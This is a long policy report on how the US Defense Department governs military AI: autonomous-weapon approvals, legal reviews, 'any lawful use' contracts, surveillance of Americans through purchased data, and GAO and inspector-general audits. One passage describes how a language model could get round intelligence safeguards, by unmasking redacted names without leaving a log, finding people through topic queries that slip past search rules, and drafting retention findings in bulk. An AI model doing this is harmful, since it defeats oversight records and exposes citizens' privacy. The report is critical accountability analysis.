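A weapon has to go through both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved. The directive does not quantify "substantially", and the people running a programme are usually the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

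In cases of urgent military need, any of the four approving officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. The one-sentence provision sets no time limit. A waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and have lawyers review it. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

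Outsiders cannot tell how often the department has approved, refused or waived anything. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on any particular weapon's review. Little had changed by June 2026, when DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. The written procedure is demanding, but there is almost no public evidence of how strictly officials apply it.

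### The weapons legal review

The legal review is older than the directive and also covers ordinary weapons. The department's law-of-war policy, Directive 2311.01, requires lawyers to examine every weapon the department intends to buy or modify. In the Army, Navy and Air Force, lawyers under the service's judge advocate general usually do this work. The department's General Counsel coordinates the review for weapons that go to the senior officials.

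The lawyers ask whether the weapon would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, whether troops can direct it at a military target, and whether any treaty or other rule bans it. They consider its normal, intended use and do not try to predict unlawful uses, such as a soldier killing a prisoner with a lawful rifle. Other lawyers advise on individual attacks.

An autonomous weapon needs a preliminary review before development, a full review before fielding, and another review if it is modified. This works well for a shell, which will behave in ten years much as it did in its tests. But an AI model can change every few months while keeping its name and its place in the weapon.

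Suppose a recognition model mistakes 2% of buses for troop carriers, and a lawyer approves the weapon partly on that figure. Engineers then retrain the model on new images. Its overall accuracy improves, but it now mistakes 6% of buses for troop carriers. The engineers could truthfully call the update an improvement, yet the lawyer's opinion would rest on an outdated figure. The directive requires new testing after changes to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse, but it does not specify how large a software change must be before lawyers have to review the weapon again.

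Repeating the full review for every update could force troops to keep using a worse model while they wait. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months, and Trump's memorandum calls for the most advanced commercial models to reach national security staff "without delay". Instead of repeating the full review, a lawyer could approve a weapon on condition that its error rates stay within set limits, and review it again only when a new version fails the tests. The legal review would then depend on the testers, whose office has shrunk by about half.

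### Principles, tenets and 64 lines of effort

A softer set of rules applies to all of the department's AI, whether or not it is part of a weapon. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles:

- **Responsible:** staff use appropriate judgment and care and remain answerable for the AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods.
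- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses and undergoes testing for them throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

Language models fit some of these rules badly. Unlike a program that finds vehicles in drone video, a chatbot that both summarises intelligence and drafts strike plans has no well-defined use, so nobody could test it for all its uses as the fourth principle requires. The department could comply by approving a model only for particular tasks, but it would lose much of the convenience of having one.

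A May 2021 memorandum from the deputy secretary turned the principles into six priorities, or "tenets", for Responsible AI. They cover governance, troops' trust, developing and buying AI, setting requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. In 2022 the department published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. According to GAO, the department's stated aim was to speed up adoption by making AI trustworthy, and the work has since run into staffing and collaboration problems.

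The principles are more binding for autonomous weapons than for other software, because the officials who conduct the senior review must check that a weapon follows them. No equivalent check is required before other AI is used.

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy also changed what "responsible" means. According to GAO, Responsible AI now means using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also made a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it. Freedom from a supplier's restrictions is not evidence that a model is accurate, though the department can argue that elected leaders, not companies, should set the limits on lawful force. The five principles still seem to apply, since GAO described Responsible AI in October 2026 as the department's way of putting them into practice.

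### The rules Trump rescinded and the rules that never applied

For about 20 months, another set of rules covered AI in national security systems, including software that was not a weapon, such as targeting software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, and a framework published with it divided risky uses into prohibited and high-impact ones. The framework prohibited removing a person from decisions critical to the president's use of nuclear weapons, and using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. For high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system, keep people in charge of it and maintain an inventory. Agencies supervised themselves and could waive some of these requirements.

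Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes. It also rescinded "associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework, though the memorandum does not name it. The White House said earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. EPIC, a privacy group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

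The White House's Office of Management and Budget requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who oversee it, but national security systems are exempt. These rules therefore require a written impact assessment for a model that helps decide disability payments, but not for a model on a classified network that helps decide what to bomb.

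A replacement may be coming or already in force. Trump gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, until 3 September to issue a policy on AI in these systems. The policy should follow the civilian rules as far as "appropriate". He also ordered a classified annex and, by early October, standard testing methods for national security AI. If these documents require testing before use and name someone who can refuse approval, they could close much of the gap. It is unclear whether the policy or the testing methods have appeared, and outsiders will not be able to read the annex.

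### A munition and a target list

Two imaginary systems show how the rules work together. One is a munition that circles over a battlefield and attacks any armoured vehicle it finds. The other is a language model that runs on a classified network. It reads drone reports and intercepted messages, ranks 200 sites as possible targets and gives reasons for each. An officer approves 40, and aircraft bomb them.

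| Check | Munition that selects its own targets | Language model that ranks targets |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by three senior officials | Before development and before fielding, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver | None |
| Weapons legal review | Before development, before fielding and after modification | None |
| Testing under realistic conditions | Directive 3000.09 requires it | Depends on how the department buys the software |
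| Ethical principles | Senior officials must verify compliance | The principles apply, but no fixed approval point enforces them |
| Civilian AI rules | Exempt | Exempt |
| Law of war in each attack | Applies | Applies |

All of the rules apply to the munition. It counts as autonomous because "any armoured vehicle" is a type of target and not a specific group, and no exemption fits because it attacks instead of defending. If the Army later wanted it to hunt radar stations, the change of target would probably require another review by the senior officials.

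The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover the model. The bombs have had legal reviews, perhaps decades ago, but those reviews did not consider how anyone would choose the targets. The model does need a security authorisation to run on a classified network, but that process deals with intrusions and leaks, so a model that mistakes hospitals for barracks could still pass.

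One could argue that software this close to an attack is part of the weapon. Just Security considers it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action falls under the definitions. Even if officials accepted the argument, the model would still not need the senior review. The combined system would be semi-autonomous because an officer selects the targets, and the directive's description of semi-autonomous weapons includes ones that point out possible targets to operators. Classifying the software as part of the weapon would still help by requiring realistic testing, understandable controls, trained operators, monitoring after fielding and a legal review.

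CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon, even if it only commands other machines. Its argument is persuasive for software that sends out drones by itself, since the existing definition depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. The target list would remain outside that definition as long as an officer had to approve each strike. A House committee's draft of the defence act would go further and extend the directive to software that recommends targets. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst, told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that this would be a "big change", which suggests he also thinks the current rules exclude such software.

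Software that falls outside the directive may still be tested. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Feinberg made the Maven Smart System a formal programme of record, according to CSIS. That status normally brings a regular budget and more of the department's standard purchasing and testing rules. How much testing each new language model inside Maven gets depends on how officials apply those rules.

### Does the commander's duty cover the gap?

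The department says the law already covers every attack, whatever software the staff used. Its official told NOTUS that responsibility for using any AI tool lawfully lies with the operator and the chain of command, not "within the software itself". Commanders must attack only military targets, take feasible precautions to confirm what they are attacking, and call off a strike if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Trump's memorandum similarly places accountability for AI in the chain of command and not with outside regulators, according to Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations.

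This position has considerable merit. Human analysts also draw up bad target lists, and the department has never put an analyst or a paper map through a weapons review. A lawyer advising on a particular strike can consider who lives near the target, which no product review could do. An officer who approves targets can also catch a mistake before anyone fires, but nobody has that chance once an autonomous munition is searching for targets on its own.

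The duty to take precautions also applies to a commander who launches an autonomous munition, but the department did not consider it enough in that case. It added testing, training and two rounds of approval, presumably because a commander cannot find out during a war how often a machine is wrong. An officer with a ranked list has the same difficulty. Being required to take precautions does not help that officer find out whether the model has ever worked in this kind of city, or whether last week's update made it worse.

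The law also judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If an officer sensibly trusts a model that the department supplied and the model is wrong, civilians may die without the officer breaking the law. Responsibility would then have to fall on whoever chose the model and decided how much to test it, but the law of individual attacks barely covers those people. It also assesses each strike separately, while a fault in a model can affect every target list it produces.

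Early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. If the reports are right, the fault was in the target information, which a legal review of the weapon would not have examined. The commander's duty to verify the target applied but did not prevent the strike. The incident does not show that AI caused the mistake, and people made similar ones long before AI.

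Much therefore depends on how carefully officers can check what the software gives them. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of that war, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams worked in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets months earlier. Still, witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough when AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Clark worries that the reasoning behind an AI-generated plan is almost impossible to follow, whereas ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise who catch one another's errors.

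The department could test its argument by recording how long officers spend on each recommendation, how often they reject one and how often they are right. If they regularly caught the model's mistakes, that would be good evidence that their approval works as a check. Directive 3000.09 requires the department to collect performance data on autonomous weapons after their first operational tests, but does not require this for software that only recommends targets.

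## Is "any lawful use" a sufficient limit?

The department relies on existing law for far more than air strikes. It wants every AI contract to allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers cannot forbid anything the law permits. Surveillance of Americans is a good test of that policy, because the law on it is detailed and, according to the department, already prevents abuse.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

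The clause comes from the Department of War's AI strategy, a six-page memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The department had not published the wording by February, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

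The clause implements the strategy's new definition of Responsible AI, which rules out models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that the definition can cover technical restrictions as well as contractual ones, so it would also rule out a model trained to refuse certain lawful requests.

Hegseth also wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend. This ranking can reasonably be defended in a war, since troops with worse software than the enemy may die, and an old model may make more mistakes than its replacement. But the ranking should depend on the use. A month of extra testing matters far more for a program that labels people as threats than for one that forecasts demand for spare parts, yet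 the memorandum applies the same ranking to both.

Two of its orders put the ranking into practice. The CDAO must get new models to users within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which Emil Michael was to establish, may waive requirements that are not in a statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth listed testing among the barriers that the department was "blowing up". *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on procurement law, argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. It adds that the clause shifts risk management from suppliers to the department, which is losing the contracting staff needed for it.

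### The department's case

Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the Secretary, and Congress writes the laws that bind them both, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports Michael's argument that no single private company should control the military's "rules" and "policies". His point does not depend on whether a company's limits are wise. If one supplier may forbid surveillance, another may forbid the defence of an ally it dislikes, and the public could not vote either of them out.

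Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* opposes the standard but concedes that it looks rational at first, because governments have a legal duty to protect citizens' rights and companies do not. The White House memorandum of June 2026 makes that duty explicit by barring the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and holding commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties.

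According to Michael, a separate ban on mass surveillance of Americans is unnecessary because law and department policy already prohibit it. The Constitution restricts searches, the Posse Comitatus Act generally keeps the military out of civilian law enforcement, and a person who intentionally conducts unauthorised electronic surveillance can go to prison. All of these limits still apply under an "any lawful use" clause. The department also employs lawyers throughout the chain of command who know these rules and the missions better than a supplier's staff could.

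Many critics accept half of the argument. Tillipman thinks that Congress and the courts should settle these questions and that contracts are a poor place to do it. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, also wants Congress to write the limits into law, while Horowitz considers human accountability through the chain of command the right approach. The dispute is therefore more about whether current law is good enough to govern military AI alone than about whether law should govern it.

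### A profile built from purchased data

Suppose an analyst in a military intelligence unit wants to know who is organizing a series of protests outside a base in the United States. The unit has bought phone-location and web-browsing data, and a language model on its classified network can read all of it. Several layers of law and policy apply.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and often requires a warrant, which a judge issues on probable cause. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended that reasoning to much shorter periods, because even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

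Both cases concerned records that the government forced a company to produce. Federal agencies say they need no warrant to buy similar information from data brokers, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026). Neither ruling settled whether they are right. So the unit would need a warrant to demand a week of someone's movements from a phone company but, in the government's view, could buy a year of them without one from a firm that gathers locations through weather apps and games.

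The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 requires the government to get an order from a special court before it taps a person's communications inside the country for intelligence purposes. Section 702, added later, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual orders. Agencies also collect what Americans write to those foreigners, and may search it later. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection can continue until the court's yearly approval runs out. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives that date as 17 March 2027. Congress is still arguing over whether agencies should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages.

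Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most other intelligence work, including bulk collection abroad. Under one such programme, the NSA stored the content of nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas for 30 days at a time, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. No court supervises collection under the order. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* reports that the military also buys commercial datasets under the order.

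The department applies the order through Manual 5240.01, in force since August 2016. The department's intelligence units may intentionally collect information about Americans only for an authorised mission and only if the information fits a permitted category. One category is "publicly available" information, which the manual defines to include anything the public can buy. If the collection is unusually large, sensitive or intrusive, which ClearanceJobs' *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* describes as "special circumstances", the head of the unit or a delegate must decide whether to go ahead. The manual forbids collecting information about Americans solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and protest.

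A 2024 framework for intelligence agencies adds protections for sensitive commercial data. A dataset counts as sensitive if it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a trivial amount that reveals their pattern of life. Each agency judges whether its own data meets either test and which safeguards to use. The framework may not cover a purchase by an operational command, because it is addressed to intelligence agencies.

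The table shows who would have to agree to each step.

| Step | Approval by a judge | Check within the executive branch |
|---|---|---|
| Read public social media posts | None | An authorised mission |
| Buy location and browsing data | None, in the government's view | An authorised mission, and a senior decision if the unit finds "special circumstances" |
| Force a phone company to hand over location records | A warrant | Lawyers approve the application |
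| Combine the datasets and put a name to an anonymous phone | None | Safeguards that the agency selects |
| Ask the model who is likely to organise the next protest | None | An authorised mission, and the ban on monitoring protected activity alone |
| Search messages collected under Section 702 for that person's name | Usually none | Search rules that the FISA court has approved, and a log |
| Tap that person's phone in the United States | A warrant or FISA order | Senior approval of the application |

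A judge is involved when the government taps a phone or compels a company to hand over records. The unit could buy, combine and analyse the data without involving a judge, and might learn where the organisers sleep, worship and see a doctor.

The internal rules still matter, because an honest lawyer should stop an analyst who only wants to watch protesters. But the ban covers collection "solely" for that purpose, so an analyst who cites a threat to the base, or a link between the organisers and a foreign group, is much more likely to get approval. Just Security warns that the administration has made foreign links easier to find by designating foreign groups as terrorists, including some alleged affiliates of the antifa movement in Europe.

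Hegseth's January memorandum may also make the data easier to combine. The CDAO can order the release of any department data to cleared users with a "valid purpose", subject to security guidelines. An office that refuses the CDAO's request for data has seven days to justify itself to Michael.

### Has AI outgrown the law?

Intelligence agencies could build profiles of people before language models existed, but it took many more staff. During the Vietnam War, an Army programme used about 1,500 agents to keep files on at least 100,000 Americans, including civil rights and anti-war groups, according to Just Security. The need for so many agents limited how many people the Army could watch, even where the rules failed to.

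Earlier software linked records mainly through a shared identifier, such as a phone number. Language models remove much of that limit. Just Security cites studies in which models matched anonymous accounts to named LinkedIn profiles from what people had written, and identified some interview participants after researchers had removed their details. An analyst can also start with an opinion and ask a model for everyone who seems to hold it.

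The department already buys the necessary data, although it has not disclosed how much. Motherboard reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. A year later, The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency receives phone location data that includes devices in the United States. These reports establish that the department had access to the data, but not that analysts used it to profile Americans.

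People on several sides agree that the law leaves this gap. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that the law does not restrict or prohibit buying bulk data and having AI analyse it. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up. The House would have had little reason to pass the bill if existing law clearly prohibited the purchases.

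Courts do adapt old law to new technology, as the department could argue from *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, but they do it slowly. The ruling in *Chatrie* came seven years after the 2019 bank robbery behind it, and the case began because prosecutors used the location data against a defendant who could challenge it. A person whose profile stays on a classified network will probably never know there is anything to challenge.

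Michael's assurance that the law already bars mass surveillance therefore depends on what he means by "mass surveillance". According to Just Security, the Pentagon does not count its bulk purchases as mass domestic surveillance. The government also does not count foreign intelligence programmes that pick up Americans' messages. If both are excluded, his assurance may well be true, but it doesn't cover the profile in the example.

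The negotiations with suppliers suggest that the gap matters in practice. According to New York Times reporting quoted in EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, the department wanted Anthropic, which refused the clause, to allow analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Yet the department accepted a ban in its contract with OpenAI. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits "all lawful purposes", but an amendment of 2 March prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data. The amendment improves on "lawful" alone and shows that the department was willing to accept a more specific limit. But, as Tillipman points out, the wording covers only "intentional" surveillance. If an analyst asks a model about a foreign network and it returns profiles of 300 Americans, the department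 could say that nobody had intended to monitor them.

AI could also weaken some of the rules for intercepted messages. Agencies must normally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official finds in writing that they need it for foreign intelligence. A model could draft thousands of these findings for the official to sign. Reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst must make a recorded request to see the name. A model might work out the name from context and leave no record. Search rules take effect when someone types an American's name or email address, but a model can find the same person from a question about a topic. These three points come from Just Security, which describes what models could do but does not document cases of it happening. Engineers could prevent some of this by logging every question and answer,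 though the agencies would have to require it.

### Who decides what "lawful" means?

Tillipman writes that under an "any lawful use" contract, the government is the first and often the only interpreter of what is lawful at the moment of use. A supplier that disagrees can usually bring a dispute later, perhaps years later. The General Counsel makes the final legal decisions within the department, but is subject to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding.

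Any organisation has to rely on its own lawyers first, but government lawyers working on secret programmes can be much less sure than a company's lawyers that a judge may one day read their advice. The Office of Legal Counsel keeps many of its opinions secret. In 2010 it advised that the government could lawfully kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom officials accused of planning terrorist attacks. A drone strike killed him the next year. The public could not read the opinion until 2014, after an appeals court ordered its release.

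Section 215 of the Patriot Act shows how far a secret interpretation of a law can depart from what the public thinks the law says. The section allowed the government to obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued in secret that the phone records of nearly everyone in the country were relevant, because investigators needed the whole collection to find the few records that mattered. The FISA court accepted this argument after hearing only the government's side. Collection under Section 215 lasted about a decade, and the public learned of it in 2013 from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the programme.

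If the NSA had wanted to analyse those records with a language model in 2010, an "any lawful use" clause would not have stopped it, because the government's lawyers and the only court that knew of the programme both considered it lawful. The example counts against the department's case, but it also shows that adding a judge doesn't solve the problem if the judge hears only one side, in secret.

The FISA court has done better at finding breaches of established rules. It called the FBI's improper searches of Section 702 data "persistent and widespread". Some of those searches were for people arrested at protests. If the court has considered how agencies may use AI on that data, its analysis is still classified.

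Officials have good reasons to hide the facts of an operation, but weaker reasons to hide their general reading of a law. The department could, without revealing a target, source or method, publish its view on whether a model may search purchased data for Americans' political opinions. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether "any lawful use" includes such searches, the case that worries them most.

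### Rules that the department can change

Only some of the limits the department cites are laws. The Constitution and FISA bind the president, but a president can replace Executive Order 12333 by signing a new one. The department can rewrite its manual with the Attorney General's approval, and it can change Directive 3000.09 on its own. Rosen also stresses in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the directive is internal policy, not a statute.

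This flexibility is useful while AI is changing rapidly, and the department has sometimes made its own rules stricter. But events in 2026 show how quickly the executive branch can remove protections. In January, Hegseth told the CDAO to align all existing AI policy with his strategy. In June, Trump rescinded the Biden-era safeguards for national security AI. The Barrier Removal Board's power to waive non-statutory requirements would, on its face, cover many of the policies the department offers as reassurance, though it is unclear whether the board has waived any.

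OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits on its models. The published extracts support this only in part. They cite Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests a fixed version. For intelligence work, they refer to "applicable" directives, which more naturally means whichever directives apply at the time. Another passage prohibits the model from directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so a change in policy might change the limit. The full contract could contain a clause that settles the matter, but it would protect only against misuse of OpenAI's models, and the department has other suppliers.

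*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) also questions the other conditions, arguing that "operational requirements" are whatever the department requires and that "well-established safety and oversight protocols" for such systems do not yet exist. It reads the sentence containing these conditions as permitting all lawful purposes without adding any practical limit.

### Lawful and wrong

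A lawful use of AI can still produce a false answer. Suppose a model searches data on one million people for 100 who are planning violence. It correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, which is still about 10,000 people. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be planning violence. Every step could be legal, and thousands of innocent people might still face extra questioning at the border or be placed on a watchlist.

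Testing would reveal such a problem if the testers knew who the real threats were. They can check a model that recognises tanks against labelled pictures. Predictions about people are harder to check, as Just Security explains. If someone the model flagged never attacks anyone, the model may have been wrong, or something may have changed the person's mind.

The department does not claim that legality makes a model accurate, and Trump's June memorandum calls for reliable systems and "rigorous" testing. A well-run department could combine a broad contract with demanding tests. But "any lawful use" removes a supplier's power to rule out a task it thinks its model is unfit for, even when the objection is technical rather than moral. For example, a company may know that its model invents names when it summarises long documents, and that may be a better reason not to use it for watchlists than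 any a lawyer could give. The department would then need testers who can find the same fault, and the authority to make users wait for the results. Such delays are hard to reconcile with a 30-day target for new models.

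## What have audits found?

Auditors have examined whether the department has the staff, policies and records to manage its AI. Since 2020, GAO and the department's inspector general have found vacant posts, overdue policies and incomplete lists of AI projects. They have published very little about how often deployed systems make mistakes.

### GAO's survey of ten AI systems

GAO published the broadest recent audit on 14 October 2026, after about two years of work. In a report accompanying a draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, senators had asked for a review of how the department implements and oversees its guidance on responsible AI.

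GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, known as components. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Between June and August 2025, each answered questions about one AI use case, such as automatic target recognition or software agents. The table shows the main results, as EconoTimes reported them.

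| What GAO found about the ten use cases | Components |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step to apply the department's governance tenet | 10 |
| Had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| Had identified operational risks | 6 (the other 4 had not) |
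| Said no requirements for the system matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

The components did better at setting up committees than at specifying and checking what a system does. Testers judge a system against its requirements, which are written statements of what it must do. If a target-recognition program has requirements for speed and range but none for reliability in bad weather, it can pass every test and still fail in fog. The three respondents who did not know about monitoring were answering for the system and should have known who would notice if it got worse, even though they may have left monitoring to another office.

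An oversight body being "in guidance" means only that a document provides for it. The nine positive answers do not show how often these bodies meet or whether any has ever stopped a system.

Ten cases are less than 3% of the 378 the department reported, and GAO warned that they cannot show how common these problems are. The survey also ended more than eight months before the department announced its agreements with eight companies for classified networks, so it provides no evidence about how the department checks the models those companies supply.

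Two components described obstacles that better management alone may not remove. Bot Mutiny reports that a Marine Corps respondent said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. One such tool is the Responsible AI Toolkit, a voluntary process for comparing a project with the department's ethical principles and best practices. A team can use a tool on a classified network only after it is installed there and a security official approves it. An Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Each answer came from one respondent in 2025, and the department may since have moved some tools onto its classified networks.

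### An unfinished plan and a council that stopped meeting

The CDAO writes the department's Responsible AI policy and provides guidance, while the components carry out the policy with their own staff and money. CDAO officials described this to GAO as a "federated, collaborative approach". It suits an organisation whose parts do very different things, but it depends on a central office that can help and on regular contact between the components, and GAO found problems with both.

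A 2023 memo authorised the CDAO's ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Bot Mutiny reports that seven were still vacant in February 2026, and that officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill them while the office reorganised. Under the federated approach, the three staff in post are supposed to give the components methods and advice, not inspect all 378 use cases, which three people could not do. Even advising is a lot of work for so few, and CDAO officials say they must also help to streamline "policy/regulatory barriers".

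The Responsible AI Working Council, formed in May 2021, is the main forum for contact between components. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risks. Officials from four components said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance structure and had trouble learning what other components did. The council has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it meets, so GAO considers it "at risk of lapsing again".

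The department has also been slow to carry out its 2022 plan. By April 2026 it had finished 35 of the plan's 64 lines of effort, or about 55%. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared this with the department's own targets of 56% by fiscal year 2024, 76% by 2025 and 84% by 2026. The 2026 deadline was still five months away, but the department had not reached its target for September 2024.

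A count of finished tasks is a crude measure that can understate or overstate progress. It gives a minor training document the same weight as a method for testing weapons, and Hegseth's January 2026 strategy may have made some of the 2022 tasks obsolete. An office can also finish a task by publishing a guide that nobody uses. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that the CDAO tracked the tasks but had no way to measure whether Responsible AI was being put into practice. The January strategy does require metrics, but they measure how new AI affects military missions.

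GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's need for staff. The department agreed to both recommendations in an email, but GAO lists them as open, with no completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration, which were still open in May 2026. That suggestion to Congress is a sign that the department's agreement does not usually lead to action.

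### How missing policies kept auditors from the systems

The inspector general's office had found similar gaps six years earlier. DoD OIG's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) was originally meant to identify weaknesses in how the department governed and protected its AI. The auditors soon learned that the department had no overall framework for governing AI, so they measured the department's progress towards one instead.

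Congress had told the department to adopt a standard definition of AI by August 2019, but the department still had none in March 2020. The auditors asked five components for their definitions and received five different answers. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager counted a missile project as AI, but the project's manager said it was not, because the missiles followed predefined flight formations. The department's current definition matches the one the Air Force gave the auditors almost word for word.

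Without a shared definition, the department could not count its projects reliably. The auditors asked 23 components for lists of their AI projects and compared them with a list the department's cost analysts had started a year earlier. The older list included projects that had already ended. The auditors recommended a central record of AI projects, and the department agreed to create one. In 2026 CDAO officials still thought their count was too low.

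The auditors also inspected computer security at four components and two contractors. Staff there did not consistently enforce strong passwords, lock idle systems, scan for viruses or look for unusual activity on their networks. An intruder could have used these weaknesses to steal AI technology. When the report came out, the auditors considered three of their 34 recommendations complete, 23 agreed to but unfinished, and eight unresolved. The Navy disputed the finding about its physical security.

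Four years later, the office narrowed another review for much the same reason. It had planned to examine both the CDAO's policies and the AI products that the CDAO buys and develops. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) explains that the policies needed so much attention that the evaluators left out the products. They said they would "consider" examining the products in future.

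The CDAO's charter had been due by 1 June 2022 but was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed a shortage of staff and the need to consult the whole department. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organisations that had merged into the CDAO, and the draft policies would have incorporated or cancelled only six of those documents. The CDAO and the department's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about which of them was responsible for it.

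The CDAO rejected part of the criticism. Its acting policy chief said the office was already following written guidance for carrying out its AI strategy, so the lack of a formally approved plan had not stopped it from managing the work. He gave the evaluators the final version, and they closed that recommendation. They also noted that the CDAO had stepped up its policy work after the evaluation began. GAO cites the charter in its 2026 report, so it has since come into force. The evaluation may well have sped up the charter, though the department was already working on it.

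Both reviews moved away from the AI itself because the rules for it were missing. Auditors usually judge an organisation against a written standard, and when there is none, they report its absence as the main finding. That is useful to know, but it also means a department with late policies can unintentionally postpone closer inspection of its systems.

### What the public can read of the classified audits

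The inspector general has also reviewed AI in secret intelligence work. The office announced in August 2020 that it would evaluate the National Security Agency's AI, ended the evaluation in July 2021 and restarted it a month later jointly with the NSA's own inspector general, according to Inside Defense. The aim was to assess how the agency used AI in signals intelligence, which includes intercepted communications, and whether it followed official guidance.

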